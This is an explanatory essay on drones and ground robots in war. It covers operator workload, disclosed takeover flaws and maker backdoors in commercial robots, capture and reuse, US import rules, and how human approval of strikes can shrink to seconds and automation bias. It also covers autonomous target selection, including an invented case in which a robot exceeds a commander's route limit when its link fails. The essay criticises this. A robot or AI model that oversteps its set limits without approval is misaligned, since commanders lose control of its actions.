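While an operator flies one drone by hand, the others continue with no one watching them closely. In the FleetScape experiment, pilots with ten simulated drones were much less aware of which ones were in trouble than pilots with five. With a one-at-a-time system, the danger is greatest in the final minutes, when the operator is looking through one camera and a second drone may be reaching its target.

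Software can stagger the drones' arrivals so that only one needs the operator at a time. It can also warn the operator that arrivals will overlap, but in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment such warnings distracted people from more urgent problems. A simple automatic delay may therefore work better than a warning the operator has to act on.

Software can also reduce an operator's workload by displaying a summary of the group, such as a heat map of where its members are, instead of each robot. But Hunt and colleagues point out that operators often still need to see individual robots to work out what has gone wrong. An operator who has watched only the summary must then learn a robot's situation from the beginning, which makes each interaction longer.

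Hunt and colleagues also suggest managing changes in the group's size. Several participants described relief when a simulated swarm shrank, but after a loss of two drones, participants still tended to rate the task at least as hard as when the swarm had stayed at the smaller size. Reductions of eight or more removed this leftover effort and slightly improved accuracy, so an overloaded operator might benefit more from giving up eight drones at once than from giving them up two at a time. This is tentative because the experiment tested only monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that software can do most monitoring, and that operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. A test closer to that work would have people fly one drone by hand for several minutes and then ask them what had happened to the others.

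## When someone else takes control of the robot

Software that lets one operator direct ten drones also lets an intruder direct all ten. The intruder may have a clear picture, enough time and a reliable link, but should not be in control. Outsiders can gain control of a robot by exploiting a security flaw, using access that its maker or a supplier has kept, capturing it, or buying it. Regulators have concentrated on flaws and foreign makers, but most of the documented harm comes from drones that armed groups and criminals bought.

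### Security flaws in commercial robots

In September 2025 two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, disclosed a flaw in four models from the Chinese company Unitree, including its Go2 robot dog. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of one of these robots, which could then take over others nearby, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2, and Makris says the police ignored the researchers' attempts to warn them. The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

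Unitree responded better in 2026. In August the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take over the computer that moves the G1 EDU, a version of its humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree had already blocked the attack as Laflamme had demonstrated it, by tightening its cloud service in July. He had shown the attack spreading between two robots in one room, so spread through a large fleet is still only a possibility. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that Unitree released new software on 1 September that reportedly stops the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked it. He praised the company's security team and received $6,700 in rewards for his work. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes another critical flaw, in the Go2, which became public in October and has no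 known attacks.

Like some Chinese robots, the Vision 60 has serious flaws. Armed forces and security teams use this robot dog, made by the American company Ghost Robotics. In July 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published three flaws in the robot's control app. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an intruder on the robot's local network could watch its cameras, steer it, or lock out the operator. INCIBE reported no fix for these flaws and had reported none for an earlier set in the same robot.

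These accounts describe what researchers found or tested, not attacks by criminals or hostile states. But an attacker who only watches through a robot's cameras could easily go unnoticed, so the lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none has happened.

### Access that makers and suppliers keep

Unitree's older Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that its owners hadn't been told about. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found the service's public web interface could see where the robots were and watch live video from those online. If the owner had kept the default password, an outsider could also drive the robot. Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been exposed at some point.

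John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called this an intentional breach of national security. Makris, who found the service with Finisterre, said he couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to spy or had just been careless. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained a management key, and it shut the service down. Even if that is true, the access was dangerous, because anyone who steals a maker's key can use it to reach customers' robots.

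Researchers and Unitree also disagree about what data the company's newer robots send. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that a G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of the field, says that the reported transfers included audio. According to Pandaily, Unitree says its robots work offline by default and, once the user connects them, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status. The researchers examined a robot's network traffic, which is better evidence than a company's description of its policy, but their findings do not show what anyone did with the data.

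A supplier can also stop a robot without being able to steer it. Ukraine had its own users register their Starlink terminals, and SpaceX, which runs the network, cut off unregistered ones. Russian units lost Starlink as a result in February 2026. Ukraine depends on SpaceX too. In 2022 the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack with sea drones.

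### Capture and reuse

Both armies in Ukraine salvage crashed drones for motors, cameras and batteries. A captured drone can also reveal where its crew works if its memory still holds the launch point or video of the take-off. Ground robots are more valuable to capture. If a TERMIT loses its link and stops, whoever reaches it first can take both the vehicle and its load.

Captured machines can be dangerous to the people who take them. In October 2016 Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq brought down a small Islamic State drone and took it away to examine. A bomb hidden inside killed two of them and wounded two French soldiers. In April 2025 Russian soldiers circulated a video warning that some captured Ukrainian drones contained malicious software that could damage the equipment used to reprogram them. Such traps make reuse slower and riskier even if only a few drones contain them.

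An enemy can also copy a captured design. The American LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000, is based on a Shahed that the United States obtained and took apart. Locking the original's software does little to prevent copying, because the copier can write new software.

### Armed groups and criminals as buyers

An attacker who buys a drone doesn't need to defeat its security. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State dropped grenades from consumer drones. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations forces, later said that 70 drones had flown in one 24-hour period and had nearly halted the Iraqi advance. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used commercial drones to drop explosives on Israeli observation towers and remote-controlled machine guns along the Gaza border. Israeli operators lost some of their cameras and weapons during the attack.

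Mexico's defence ministry counted five attacks by criminal groups with explosive-carrying drones in 2020 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023. Better reporting may explain part of this fiftyfold rise, but probably not all of it. Elsewhere, criminals mostly use drones to carry things. Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025, up 43 percent, many of them linked to smuggling.

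These groups had little need for autonomy, since a pilot with an ordinary controller could do the job. But they can run short of pilots, as armies do. Group-control software could let a gang with two good pilots fly more drones at once, so who buys the software may matter more than the price of the drones.

### Does a low price make a robot insecure?

Cheap robots appear often in reports of security flaws partly because researchers can afford them. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that affordability is the main reason his field concentrates on Unitree. A count of published flaws would therefore make cheap robots look less secure than expensive ones even if both were equally insecure.

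A robot's price does not reliably indicate how secure it is. The Vision 60 sells for well over $100,000, yet its control page required no login. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues partly broke the encryption of the far cheaper G1, but they still call its security design the most mature they have seen in commercial robotics.

Small margins can leave little money for security, but a maker that sells many robots can spread the cost. If Unitree spent $1 million a year on security, it would spend about $180 for each of the 5,500 humanoids it shipped in 2025, or 3 percent of the price of its cheapest humanoid. A company that sold 200 robots would have to add $5,000 to the price of each to cover the same budget. Small makers of cheap robots can least afford security, and Ukraine has many of them.

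Shared software also weakens the link between price and security. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's entry on the September 2025 flaw, *CVE-2025-35027*, the four affected models shared the same firmware, the built-in software that runs a machine. One of them, the H1 humanoid, costs around $90,000, more than 50 times the price of a Go2, but had the same flaw.

A shared flaw can be quick to fix if it is on the maker's servers. In 2026, a researcher found that he could control one Shark robot vacuum through another. He took over only his own machines, but in 24 hours he saw about 674,000 serial numbers with the type of reply linked to the feature he had used. The maker fixed the problem in its cloud service in July, so owners didn't have to install anything, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports.

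Flaws inside the robot are harder to fix. A hacker group's new database has evidence of fixes for only 127 of 255 robot flaws (49.8 percent), compared with 90 percent for AI software. Makers may have fixed some of the others without announcing it. For expendable robots, updates matter less than how secure the robots are when they leave the factory. A supply robot that survives two trips may be lost before an update arrives, and its replacement may have the same flaw.

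Expensive robots have similar flaws, so a low price does not by itself explain weak security. But low prices allow people to use far more identical robots, which makes each flaw more valuable to an attacker.

### American limits on foreign drones and robots

The United States has responded mainly by restricting where drones and robots come from. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must approve most electronic devices before anyone can sell them in the country. In December 2025 it stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, with some exceptions. On 28 July 2026 it did the same for mobile robots, after security agencies warned that foreign intelligence services could use the robots for surveillance or "remotely commandeer" them (FCC, 2026).

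The rule covers networked robots weighing more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). But an FCC fact sheet (2026) says that shops may keep selling models the FCC has already approved, owners may keep using them, and the rule does not affect purchases by federal agencies. The rule can therefore keep out a new model with better security while an older one with known flaws stays on sale.

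A robot is exempt from the rule if American-made components account for more than 65 percent of its value, a threshold that rises to 70 percent in 2029. The exemption makes sense as industrial policy and reduces dependence on a rival for parts, but it is a poor test of security because the value of a robot's components does not show whether a stranger can log in to it. The Department of War can also exempt individual products, but K&L Gates expects those decisions to depend more on promises to manufacture in America than on a technical audit.

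The rule also makes it harder to repair flaws. Paganini (2026) reports in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* that makers are allowed to issue security updates for approved robots until 2029, but changes to hardware need a separate waiver. An update may not be enough to fix a fault in a chip.

Drone users could face higher costs. In July 2026 the FCC proposed to stop imports and sales of foreign "military-grade" drones, including models it had already approved. Rupprecht Law (2026), a firm that advises drone operators, says the category would include drones of 55 pounds or more, crop sprayers, thermal cameras, lidar, docking stations, software for swarms or light shows, and drones built to carry military equipment. A fire service looking for a missing person at night needs a thermal camera, and an electricity company may need a dock for routine inspections.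 They could keep using what they own but would struggle to replace it with the same model.

DJI, the Chinese company that makes the Mavic, sells more than half of the drones bought in the United States, according to *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026). TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC* reports that the company is challenging the import ban in court and has called the plan to withdraw approved models a "total reversal". The FCC says that more than $4 billion has gone to American drone and component makers since December 2025. DroneXL points out that this is the agency's own figure. The figure also doesn't show how much more users are paying.

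The limits are also hard to enforce. Moon (2026), in *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*, reports that several firms are suspected of selling DJI products under their own names. Another FCC proposal would take the approved products of nine named companies off the market.

### Countermeasures and their weaknesses

Export controls have slowed the spread of cheap drones but not stopped it. DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, and China began requiring export licences for some drones and parts in September 2023. Both armies still fly DJI's Mavic drones, because resellers can buy them in other countries. Controls work better on specialised equipment, such as swarm software or military jammers, than on motors and cameras that hobbyists also use.

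Registration mostly catches careless owners. American rules require owners to register most drones, and most registered drones must broadcast their identity and position. A cartel can build an unregistered drone that doesn't broadcast either. Registration worked against Russia's Starlink terminals because each one needed a continuing service that the supplier could withdraw, but a drone that connects directly to its pilot's controller needs no such service.

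Component tracking, which the FCC has also proposed, would require makers to disclose the parts and software in each robot. Owners could then quickly find out whether a newly discovered flaw affected them, and investigators could trace a captured drone's parts to a seller. Disclosure would also make a rebranded DJI drone easier to recognise, but it wouldn't prevent an attack.

Signed updates address security flaws more directly. The maker adds a cryptographic signature to each update, and the robot rejects any version that an outsider has altered. Unitree protected its update files so weakly that its robots might accept altered ones, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the notice that made the problem public, says nobody tried to warn Unitree, because the company had been hostile to researchers in the past. But signatures can't protect owners from the maker,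 or from anyone who steals its signing key.

Remote disabling is meant for robots that have already fallen into the wrong hands. The main objection is that it gives attackers another means of attack. One of the Vision 60's flaws let an intruder use the emergency stop. Suppose an army has 1,000 robots and the enemy captures ten a month. A disabling command can deny the enemy the use of at most ten robots a month, and fewer if the captors block the signal. But if one key can disable every robot, an enemy who steals it can stop all 1,000 during an attack.

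Giving each robot its own key would limit the damage, as long as a thief couldn't steal the whole list of keys at once. In another design, the crew plugs in a cable before each trip and authorizes the robot to run for 24 hours, after which it locks itself. This leaves no disabling command for an attacker to imitate by radio, and jamming can't stop the robot from locking. Captors could still use the robot until the time ran out. If an evacuation took longer than planned, the robot could lock with a wounded soldier on board, so crews would need to allow much more time for an evacuation than for a strike. For most supply robots, which return to their crews between trips, this design is probably safer than a switch that works from anywhere.

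## Whether human approval still amounts to control

A crew may not control what its robot does, even if the robot is secure against intruders. In an account in the AI Incident Database, a Ukrainian crew attacked a building in Borysivka with a Bumblebee, a drone that can complete an attack without its pilot. Russian jammers had stopped earlier attempts. The pilot, Lipa, focused a camera on the building's eastern side. A colleague, Bober, checked the picture and a digital map and agreed that they had found the target. Lipa then flipped a switch, and software flew the drone the rest of the way.

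British companies tested a different arrangement in Wales. Eight quadcopters took off by themselves, then two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026). A person's only role was to approve the strike. Both arrangements kept a human in the loop, but Lipa and Bober had examined the building themselves before the attack, while the person in Wales had to judge targets that software had found.

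Approval amounts to control only if the person has enough time, information and power to refuse. Someone who approves attacks for many robots has less time for each decision. Commanders can partly compensate by setting limits before launch, but only for situations they can foresee.

### What "meaningful" control asks of a person

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns to limit the harm weapons cause, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013 and demanded such control over each individual attack. It said the operator and the planners need to know what is around the target, why that object has been proposed as a target, and what the weapon will do there. It also said that a person must start the attack deliberately, and that the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. An operator who presses "approve"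 without knowing why the software picked a truck would not meet this standard.

According to Hepworth and colleagues, later definitions have four elements in common. They require operators with training and clear information, the means and time for those operators to intervene, a predictable and reliable weapon, and a system of accountability that covers the weapon from design to disposal. An operator can provide only part of this, because even the most attentive pilot lacks control over a drone that behaves unpredictably.

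*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, sets two conditions for such control. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design or use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a commander would not attack a truck with children beside it, the system must not attack when children appear. The second, "tracing", requires someone involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

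Neither condition requires anyone to approve an attack at the last moment. In principle, a drone that chooses its own targets could meet both. Remote control may not be enough to meet either if the pilot doesn't understand the drone. In practice, tracking is very hard to achieve, because a commander might call off an attack for many reasons, and software can respond only to those that its designers anticipated or that it has learned.

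Control can also be spread across a whole organisation. Merel Ekelhof, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), points out that a pilot who drops a guided bomb through cloud may know little about the target, but other people have studied it, estimated the danger to civilians and given legal advice. On this view, people other than the one who presses the button exercise most of the human control in a modern air force.

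Having several people review a target helps only if each of them checks it. If three people review it in turn and each independently catches 80 percent of mistakes, fewer than 1 in 100 mistakes gets past all three. If the second and third people trust the first instead of checking, 1 in 5 gets through. The target can also change after everyone has checked it, and the last person to see it may be the only one who could notice.

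### From control to command

Hepworth and colleagues want armies to speak of "meaningful human command" instead. In military usage, command includes setting a mission's purpose and taking responsibility for it, while control concerns how subordinates carry it out. Many Western armies practise "mission command", in which a leader explains what to achieve and how much risk to accept, and subordinates work out how. Hepworth and colleagues would treat autonomous machines similarly. They argue that an army gains little from buying such machines if a person must be ready to override each one.

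Their proposal relies on training, certification and limits rather than on one operator's ability to intervene. They concede that a commander and a machine can't have the mutual trust that mission command normally requires, so the commander can only have confidence in how the machine will behave. According to FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, Norway's army already divides the work in roughly this way for a swarm of surveillance drones, with the operator deciding what should happen and software deciding how. A poor decision about how to fly a surveillance drone usually does far less harm than one about how to attack.

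Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented evacuation. A commander sends an unconscious soldier to hospital on an autonomous ground robot. The robot offers three routes, and the commander picks one with partial tree cover and tells the robot to put concealment ahead of speed. It must report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. The robot first slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The robot sends a message that doesn't get through, then takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the robot is already partway round.

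A sensible human driver would probably have done the same. But the commander's approval came too late to affect the decision, and the 5 percent limit no longer constrained the robot once the link failed. Exceeding the limit may be right for an evacuation, where waiting could kill the patient. But a strike drone that followed the same rule could find its target building empty and attack the one next door, on the assumption that the commander would have agreed. A commander who delegates needs to specify which limits a robot may exceed when the link is down, and these should not include limits on the use of force.

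These accounts put very different demands on someone in charge of 100 robots:

| Account | What it asks | What it needs with 100 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | People understand and start each attack | Enough time for every attack |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The system responds to human reasons, and someone understands it | Software that recognises the facts that matter |
| Control across an organisation | Planners, lawyers and operators each do their part | Checks that are still valid when the robots arrive |
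| Meaningful human command | A commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk | Limits that hold without a link, and few exceptions |

Only Article 36's demand requires human work that increases directly with the number of attacks. The other three let people do more of the work beforehand, so they depend more on how well those people predict the situation.

### Thirty seconds per strike

An army could assign enough people to review each strike request properly, but it would then lose much of the labour it saves by having one person run many robots. An army short of soldiers will therefore be tempted to keep the approval step but shorten it until the person approving a strike has too little time to judge it.

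The time available for each request is easy to calculate:

time per request = number of people × length of the period / number of requests

Suppose a group of drones sends 100 strike requests in 10 minutes, and five people divide the reviews between them. Together they have 5 × 600 = 3,000 seconds, or 30 seconds per request. In that time a person has to open the request, find the place on a map, look at the picture, consider who else might be there and decide.

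| People | Requests per person | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 6 |
| 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 20 | 5 | 120 |
| 100 | 1 | 600 |

Sweden plans to put one soldier in charge of a swarm of up to 100 small drones, its defence minister said in Jennings's *Sweden to field fast-tracked 'swarming drone' capability, says defence minister*. If all 100 drones each found a target within the same ten minutes, the soldier would have an average of six seconds to check each one. If a proper check takes two minutes, the army would need 20 people to check every target in that time.

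Even 30 seconds per request is optimistic, because the five people would have to work without a pause and the requests would have to arrive evenly. People tend to perform worse once they are busy more than 70 percent of the time, and to stay below that level they could spend no more than 21 seconds on each request. If all 100 requests arrive at once, then even at 30 seconds each, the last one in each person's queue waits nine and a half minutes. In that time, a truck driving at 40 km/h would travel more than 6 km.

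Some systems proceed unless a person objects in time, which makes queues more dangerous. One version of the software in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. If 100 requests arrived at once and five people each needed 30 seconds to review one, such software would carry out 95 attacks before anyone had looked at them.

Software could also sort the requests so that people spend longer on the difficult ones. If 80 easy requests take 10 seconds each, the other 20 can have 110 seconds each. This helps when the software identifies the difficult requests correctly. But a request that it gets wrong with high confidence will be sorted as easy, and a person will spend only 10 seconds checking it.

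Even a single fast drone can leave a person little time to decide on a strike. *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes a trial in which products from seven companies had to fly 2 km and then detect and lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away. The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the start of the year and that a human still decides on each strike. If the person decides before the drone finds the vehicle, they are approving a strike on something nobody has yet seen. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so a person who waits until it finds the vehicle may have only that long to decide, unless the drone circles.

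A refusal must also have some effect and not penalize the operator too heavily. Ukrainian crews earn equipment for verified strikes, but nobody can easily verify that a refused attack would have been a mistake. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms mainly in disaster response, warns that operators can keep formal responsibility but lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. Rules meant to protect human judgment can become on-screen prompts that the operator has to click, and a log of those clicks doesn't prove that anyone examined the target.

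This has reportedly already happened with airstrikes. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a program called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the person was male. One anonymous officer described his role as "a stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputed the report, saying that the system was a database and that analysts had to verify targets independently. If Abraham's sources are right, the 30-second example is plausible.

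### Ukraine's crews still have time

The time a person has for each decision depends on how many attacks that person handles, so even a huge number of drones leaves enough time if each has its own crew. Ukraine attributes about 1,000 Russian casualties a day to drones. With 25,000 to 40,000 combat pilots, that is one casualty per pilot every 25 to 40 days. Even if each casualty takes ten attacks, the average pilot attacks only once every two and a half to four days. Pilots may still have to hurry during an assault, but the shortage of attention in the example probably doesn't affect most of the war's drone strikes.

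Group control would change this, because each person would control more attacks. A Pentagon official quoted by Newsroom America said that the American software for directing mixed groups "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". A buyer can learn from this where the orders come from, but not how many seconds the operator has for each target.

Most ground-robot missions involve no use of force, so an army could automate most of the driving without weakening anyone's control over attacks. This is a good reason to apply the strictest demands only to armed missions, but it doesn't settle how much control unarmed missions need. Unarmed robots also make decisions that matter. A robot that chooses a faster, more exposed route for a wounded soldier is risking the soldier's life.

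### Automation bias

More time helps only if people use it to check the machine's suggestions. People often accept these suggestions without checking them adequately, which psychologists call automation bias. Wood and colleagues cite research suggesting that decision-support software can worsen both this bias and "action bias", the tendency to act when it would be better to wait.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges and other events in a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the other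 instruments showed it was wrong.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, used a task closer to a drone strike. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one of them again without its mark and decided from memory whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave its own answer, which was chosen at random. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their decision in 58 percent of cases in one experiment and 67 percent in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level of chance.

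These participants had reason to doubt their memories, and it is reasonable to consider a second opinion when unsure. A real crew could look at the target again and would probably know more about how often the software is wrong. But an operator with a blurred image and 30 seconds to decide is also unsure, and a confident suggestion has the most influence on someone who is unsure.

Time pressure seems to add to the problem. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues showed people online an AI prediction of whether a student would pass a course, then asked for their own. The time limit varied between 10 and 25 seconds. When the AI was wrong, people with more time disagreed with it more often. Working out who is standing beside a truck is much harder than reading a few facts about a student, so 25 seconds may be a tighter limit for a strike request than it was in this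 experiment.

Training might help, but a little could do harm. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or hostile and then consider advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The researchers measured existing knowledge and didn't train anyone, so the result can't prove that a short course would cause overconfidence, but it suggests a risk for armies that train operators in a few weeks.

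All four experiments used students or members of the public, who would not have to live with a real death. The results support the claim that people accept wrong suggestions too often, but they can't show how often a drone crew would. Even flawed checking can prevent some mistaken attacks. If 5 of the 100 strike requests are mistaken and operators accept two-thirds of those, about three mistaken attacks go ahead instead of five. This benefit is modest, although officials often present human approval as a guarantee.

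An army could measure whether operators still check requests by mixing in some that it knows are wrong, while preventing any weapon from acting on them. Airport security services do something similar when they add fake images of weapons to X-ray screens. An operator who approves everything may have excellent software or may have stopped looking, and the false requests would help tell these apart. If 5 percent of requests were false, the test would take up about 5 percent of the operators' time. To be useful, it would have to run at the same pace as combat.

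### Limits set before launch

Commanders can also make many of the important decisions before any robot leaves, by restricting where robots may attack, how long they may search and what they may hit. Wood and colleagues argue that whether a weapon is acceptable usually depends more on the context and limits of its use than on the weapon itself.

Such a plan may even involve more human thought than a series of quick approvals. If two people spend an hour studying an area and setting limits, they put in 7,200 seconds of work. For 100 attacks, that is 72 seconds each, more than twice the 30 seconds in the earlier example. They can also ask a lawyer and compare several sources without an alarm sounding, but all this work is based on the situation they expect.

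Short time limits reduce the chance that something unexpected will happen. Suppose civilian vehicles enter an area at random, on average one an hour. The chance that at least one enters is about 15 percent within 10 minutes and more than 99 percent within six hours. A smaller area also helps, since fewer vehicles will enter it. A commander who sends drones to a field for 10 minutes after watching it all morning therefore keeps far more control than one who lets them patrol a district all day, even if the software is identical.

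Limits can also be far too loose. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), citing New Scientist, describes a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front, instructed to destroy everything they encountered. Two Russian soldiers reportedly died. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) attributes the story to a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry and says the drones were to destroy anything in a given area. The area was the only limit on what they could attack, so the instructions would not have protected a medic or a soldier trying to surrender there.

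A limit on target type can fail too. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the wreckage killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) ("Russia is testing fully AI-controlled attack drones, Ukraine believes"). Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that software chose the final target. In the wreckage they found an Nvidia computer module with readable, unencrypted object-recognition code, Katola reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). Staples adds in *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026) that they found no antenna and that the software had been trained to identify propane tanks.

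The investigators work for one side in the war, but the missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. The people who sent it to look for propane tanks at a petrol station had already accepted a serious danger to civilians, whichever tank it chose. A human pilot could also have hit the wall, but one with a working link might have seen the people sheltering nearby and turned away. Limiting the software to propane tanks kept it from choosing other kinds of objects but did not protect the people beside the tanks.

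The robot also has to recognise when it reaches a limit. If jamming blocks satellite navigation and the drone's position estimate drifts by 5 percent of the distance flown, the estimate could be 500 metres off after 10 km, and the drone could cross a boundary without detecting it. Some manufacturers make their drones self-destruct as a last resort. The Danish company Nordic Wing says its Raptor attack drones do this in the air if they can't find their target, run low on power or lose their radio link for a prolonged period, according to Nordic Defence Sector. The company also says a person confirms each target. Self-destruction protects against a drone that keeps searching after its instructions are out of date, though falling debris can still hurt someone.

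### A Swedish drone picks its target

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snowy test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, and found several objects. Its software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle most valuable, and the drone flew to it and dropped explosives. InternetUA reports that the drone was BAE Systems' ALMA and that the software came from the Swedish company Scaleout. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) says in its headline that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

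People set the mission's limits and pressed the start button. A pilot with a continuous link to the drone stood by throughout but did not intervene. The pilot could therefore have stopped the attack, and was on the loop by the Pentagon's definition. Scaleout's larger claim is that the same software works without a link, in which case nobody could intervene.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a system chooses a target. A camera feeds images to an object detector about 30 times a second. The software estimates where each object is, combines several sightings to reduce the error to 1 or 2 metres, and gives every object a score. The drone pursues the object with the highest score and can switch if a higher-scoring one appears. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and searches again. Scaleout names a different aircraft and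 different targets, including radar and command vehicles, so the paper may describe another flight from the same demonstration.

How to calculate the score is an important human decision. Suppose the software multiplies a target's military value by its confidence in the identification, with a radar vehicle worth 10 and a truck worth 3. An object identified as a radar vehicle with 40 percent confidence scores 4, while one identified as a truck with 95 percent confidence scores 2.85. The drone would attack the first object instead of the truck, even though it is probably not a radar vehicle. Someone can prevent this by requiring a minimum confidence, but they have to think of it before the flight, and a commander who only draws the map might never see the numbers.

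Whether people controlled the strike depends on which account of control is used. Under Article 36's demand, pressing "start" could count as starting this particular attack if the people present knew every object on the range and would have accepted a strike on any of them. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, the test shows that the software could respond to one kind of reason, the value of a target, but not how it would respond to an ambulance or a group of villagers. The map and the mission settings may have been enough for meaningful human command.

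The strike was probably safe because it took place on a range, where the organisers could keep people away and control what stood inside the boundary. A wrong choice would have destroyed the wrong vehicle and perhaps nothing worse. If an army drew the same boundary around a village, the software would rank whatever it found there. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that when software selects targets, it becomes harder to establish who made the decision and how well they understood the risks. After a mistake, investigators would have to consider the person who drew the boundary, the person who set the scores and the person who pressed the button, although none of them chose the vehicle.

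### Time to hold fire

Robots could give people more time to decide. A soldier who sees a person with a rifle may have to shoot at once to survive. The operator of a ground robot is kilometres away and can let the person shoot first, at the risk of losing a $12,000 machine. A cautious army could therefore require robot crews to be more certain than infantry before they fire.

This works best for a ground robot with plenty of power and no friendly soldiers nearby. An FPV drone has minutes of battery left when it reaches a target and may not be able to return, so its pilot has to attack something or waste the drone. Waiting is safe for a ground robot's operator, but it can endanger soldiers in a Ukrainian trench if the figure with the rifle is moving towards them. And an operator with 20 other requests in the queue can't spend an extra minute on this one, even if the robot can wait.

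### Surrendering to a robot

Operators most need time to hold fire when the enemy surrenders. The laws of war forbid attacking a soldier who has clearly shown an intention to surrender and is not trying to fight or escape. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's NC13 unit attacked a Russian dugout with FPV drones and ground robots until the soldiers inside waved a cardboard sign asking to surrender. Washington Monthly reports that drone operators watched on camera as the Russians left the ruins. A Ukrainian soldier approached only when they were lying face down.

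The operators had to read the sign, decide it was genuine, stop the remaining attacks and keep watching in case the Russians changed their minds. They could do this because people were following that one position closely. The robots had forced the surrender but couldn't search or guard the prisoners, so a person still had to walk up to them.

Soldiers can also surrender to a drone when no robot has attacked their position. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier alone in a trench pleaded through gestures with the crew of a Ukrainian drone, The Wall Street Journal reported. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and he reached the Ukrainian lines alive. His gestures had no agreed meaning, but the crew understood them because they could imagine what a man in his situation might want.

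This would be much harder for target-recognition software. A detector that labels objects as "person" or "vehicle" gives a surrendering soldier the same label as an attacking one. Designers could train software to recognise raised hands or a white flag, but a soldier lying face down may be surrendering, taking cover, aiming a rifle or badly wounded. Soldiers might also fake a surrender to get close to a robot. A person can misjudge these situations too, but can use what happened a minute earlier, such as the cardboard sign, to interpret what the soldier is doing now.

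Approval given before the attack doesn't solve the problem of surrender, because soldiers may wave a sign to surrender after the drone has lost its link to the operator. In a large attack, even if the link works, the operator may already be reviewing another strike request. Following a surrender for five minutes takes as much attention as reviewing ten strike requests for 30 seconds each, and the operator can't do it in advance.

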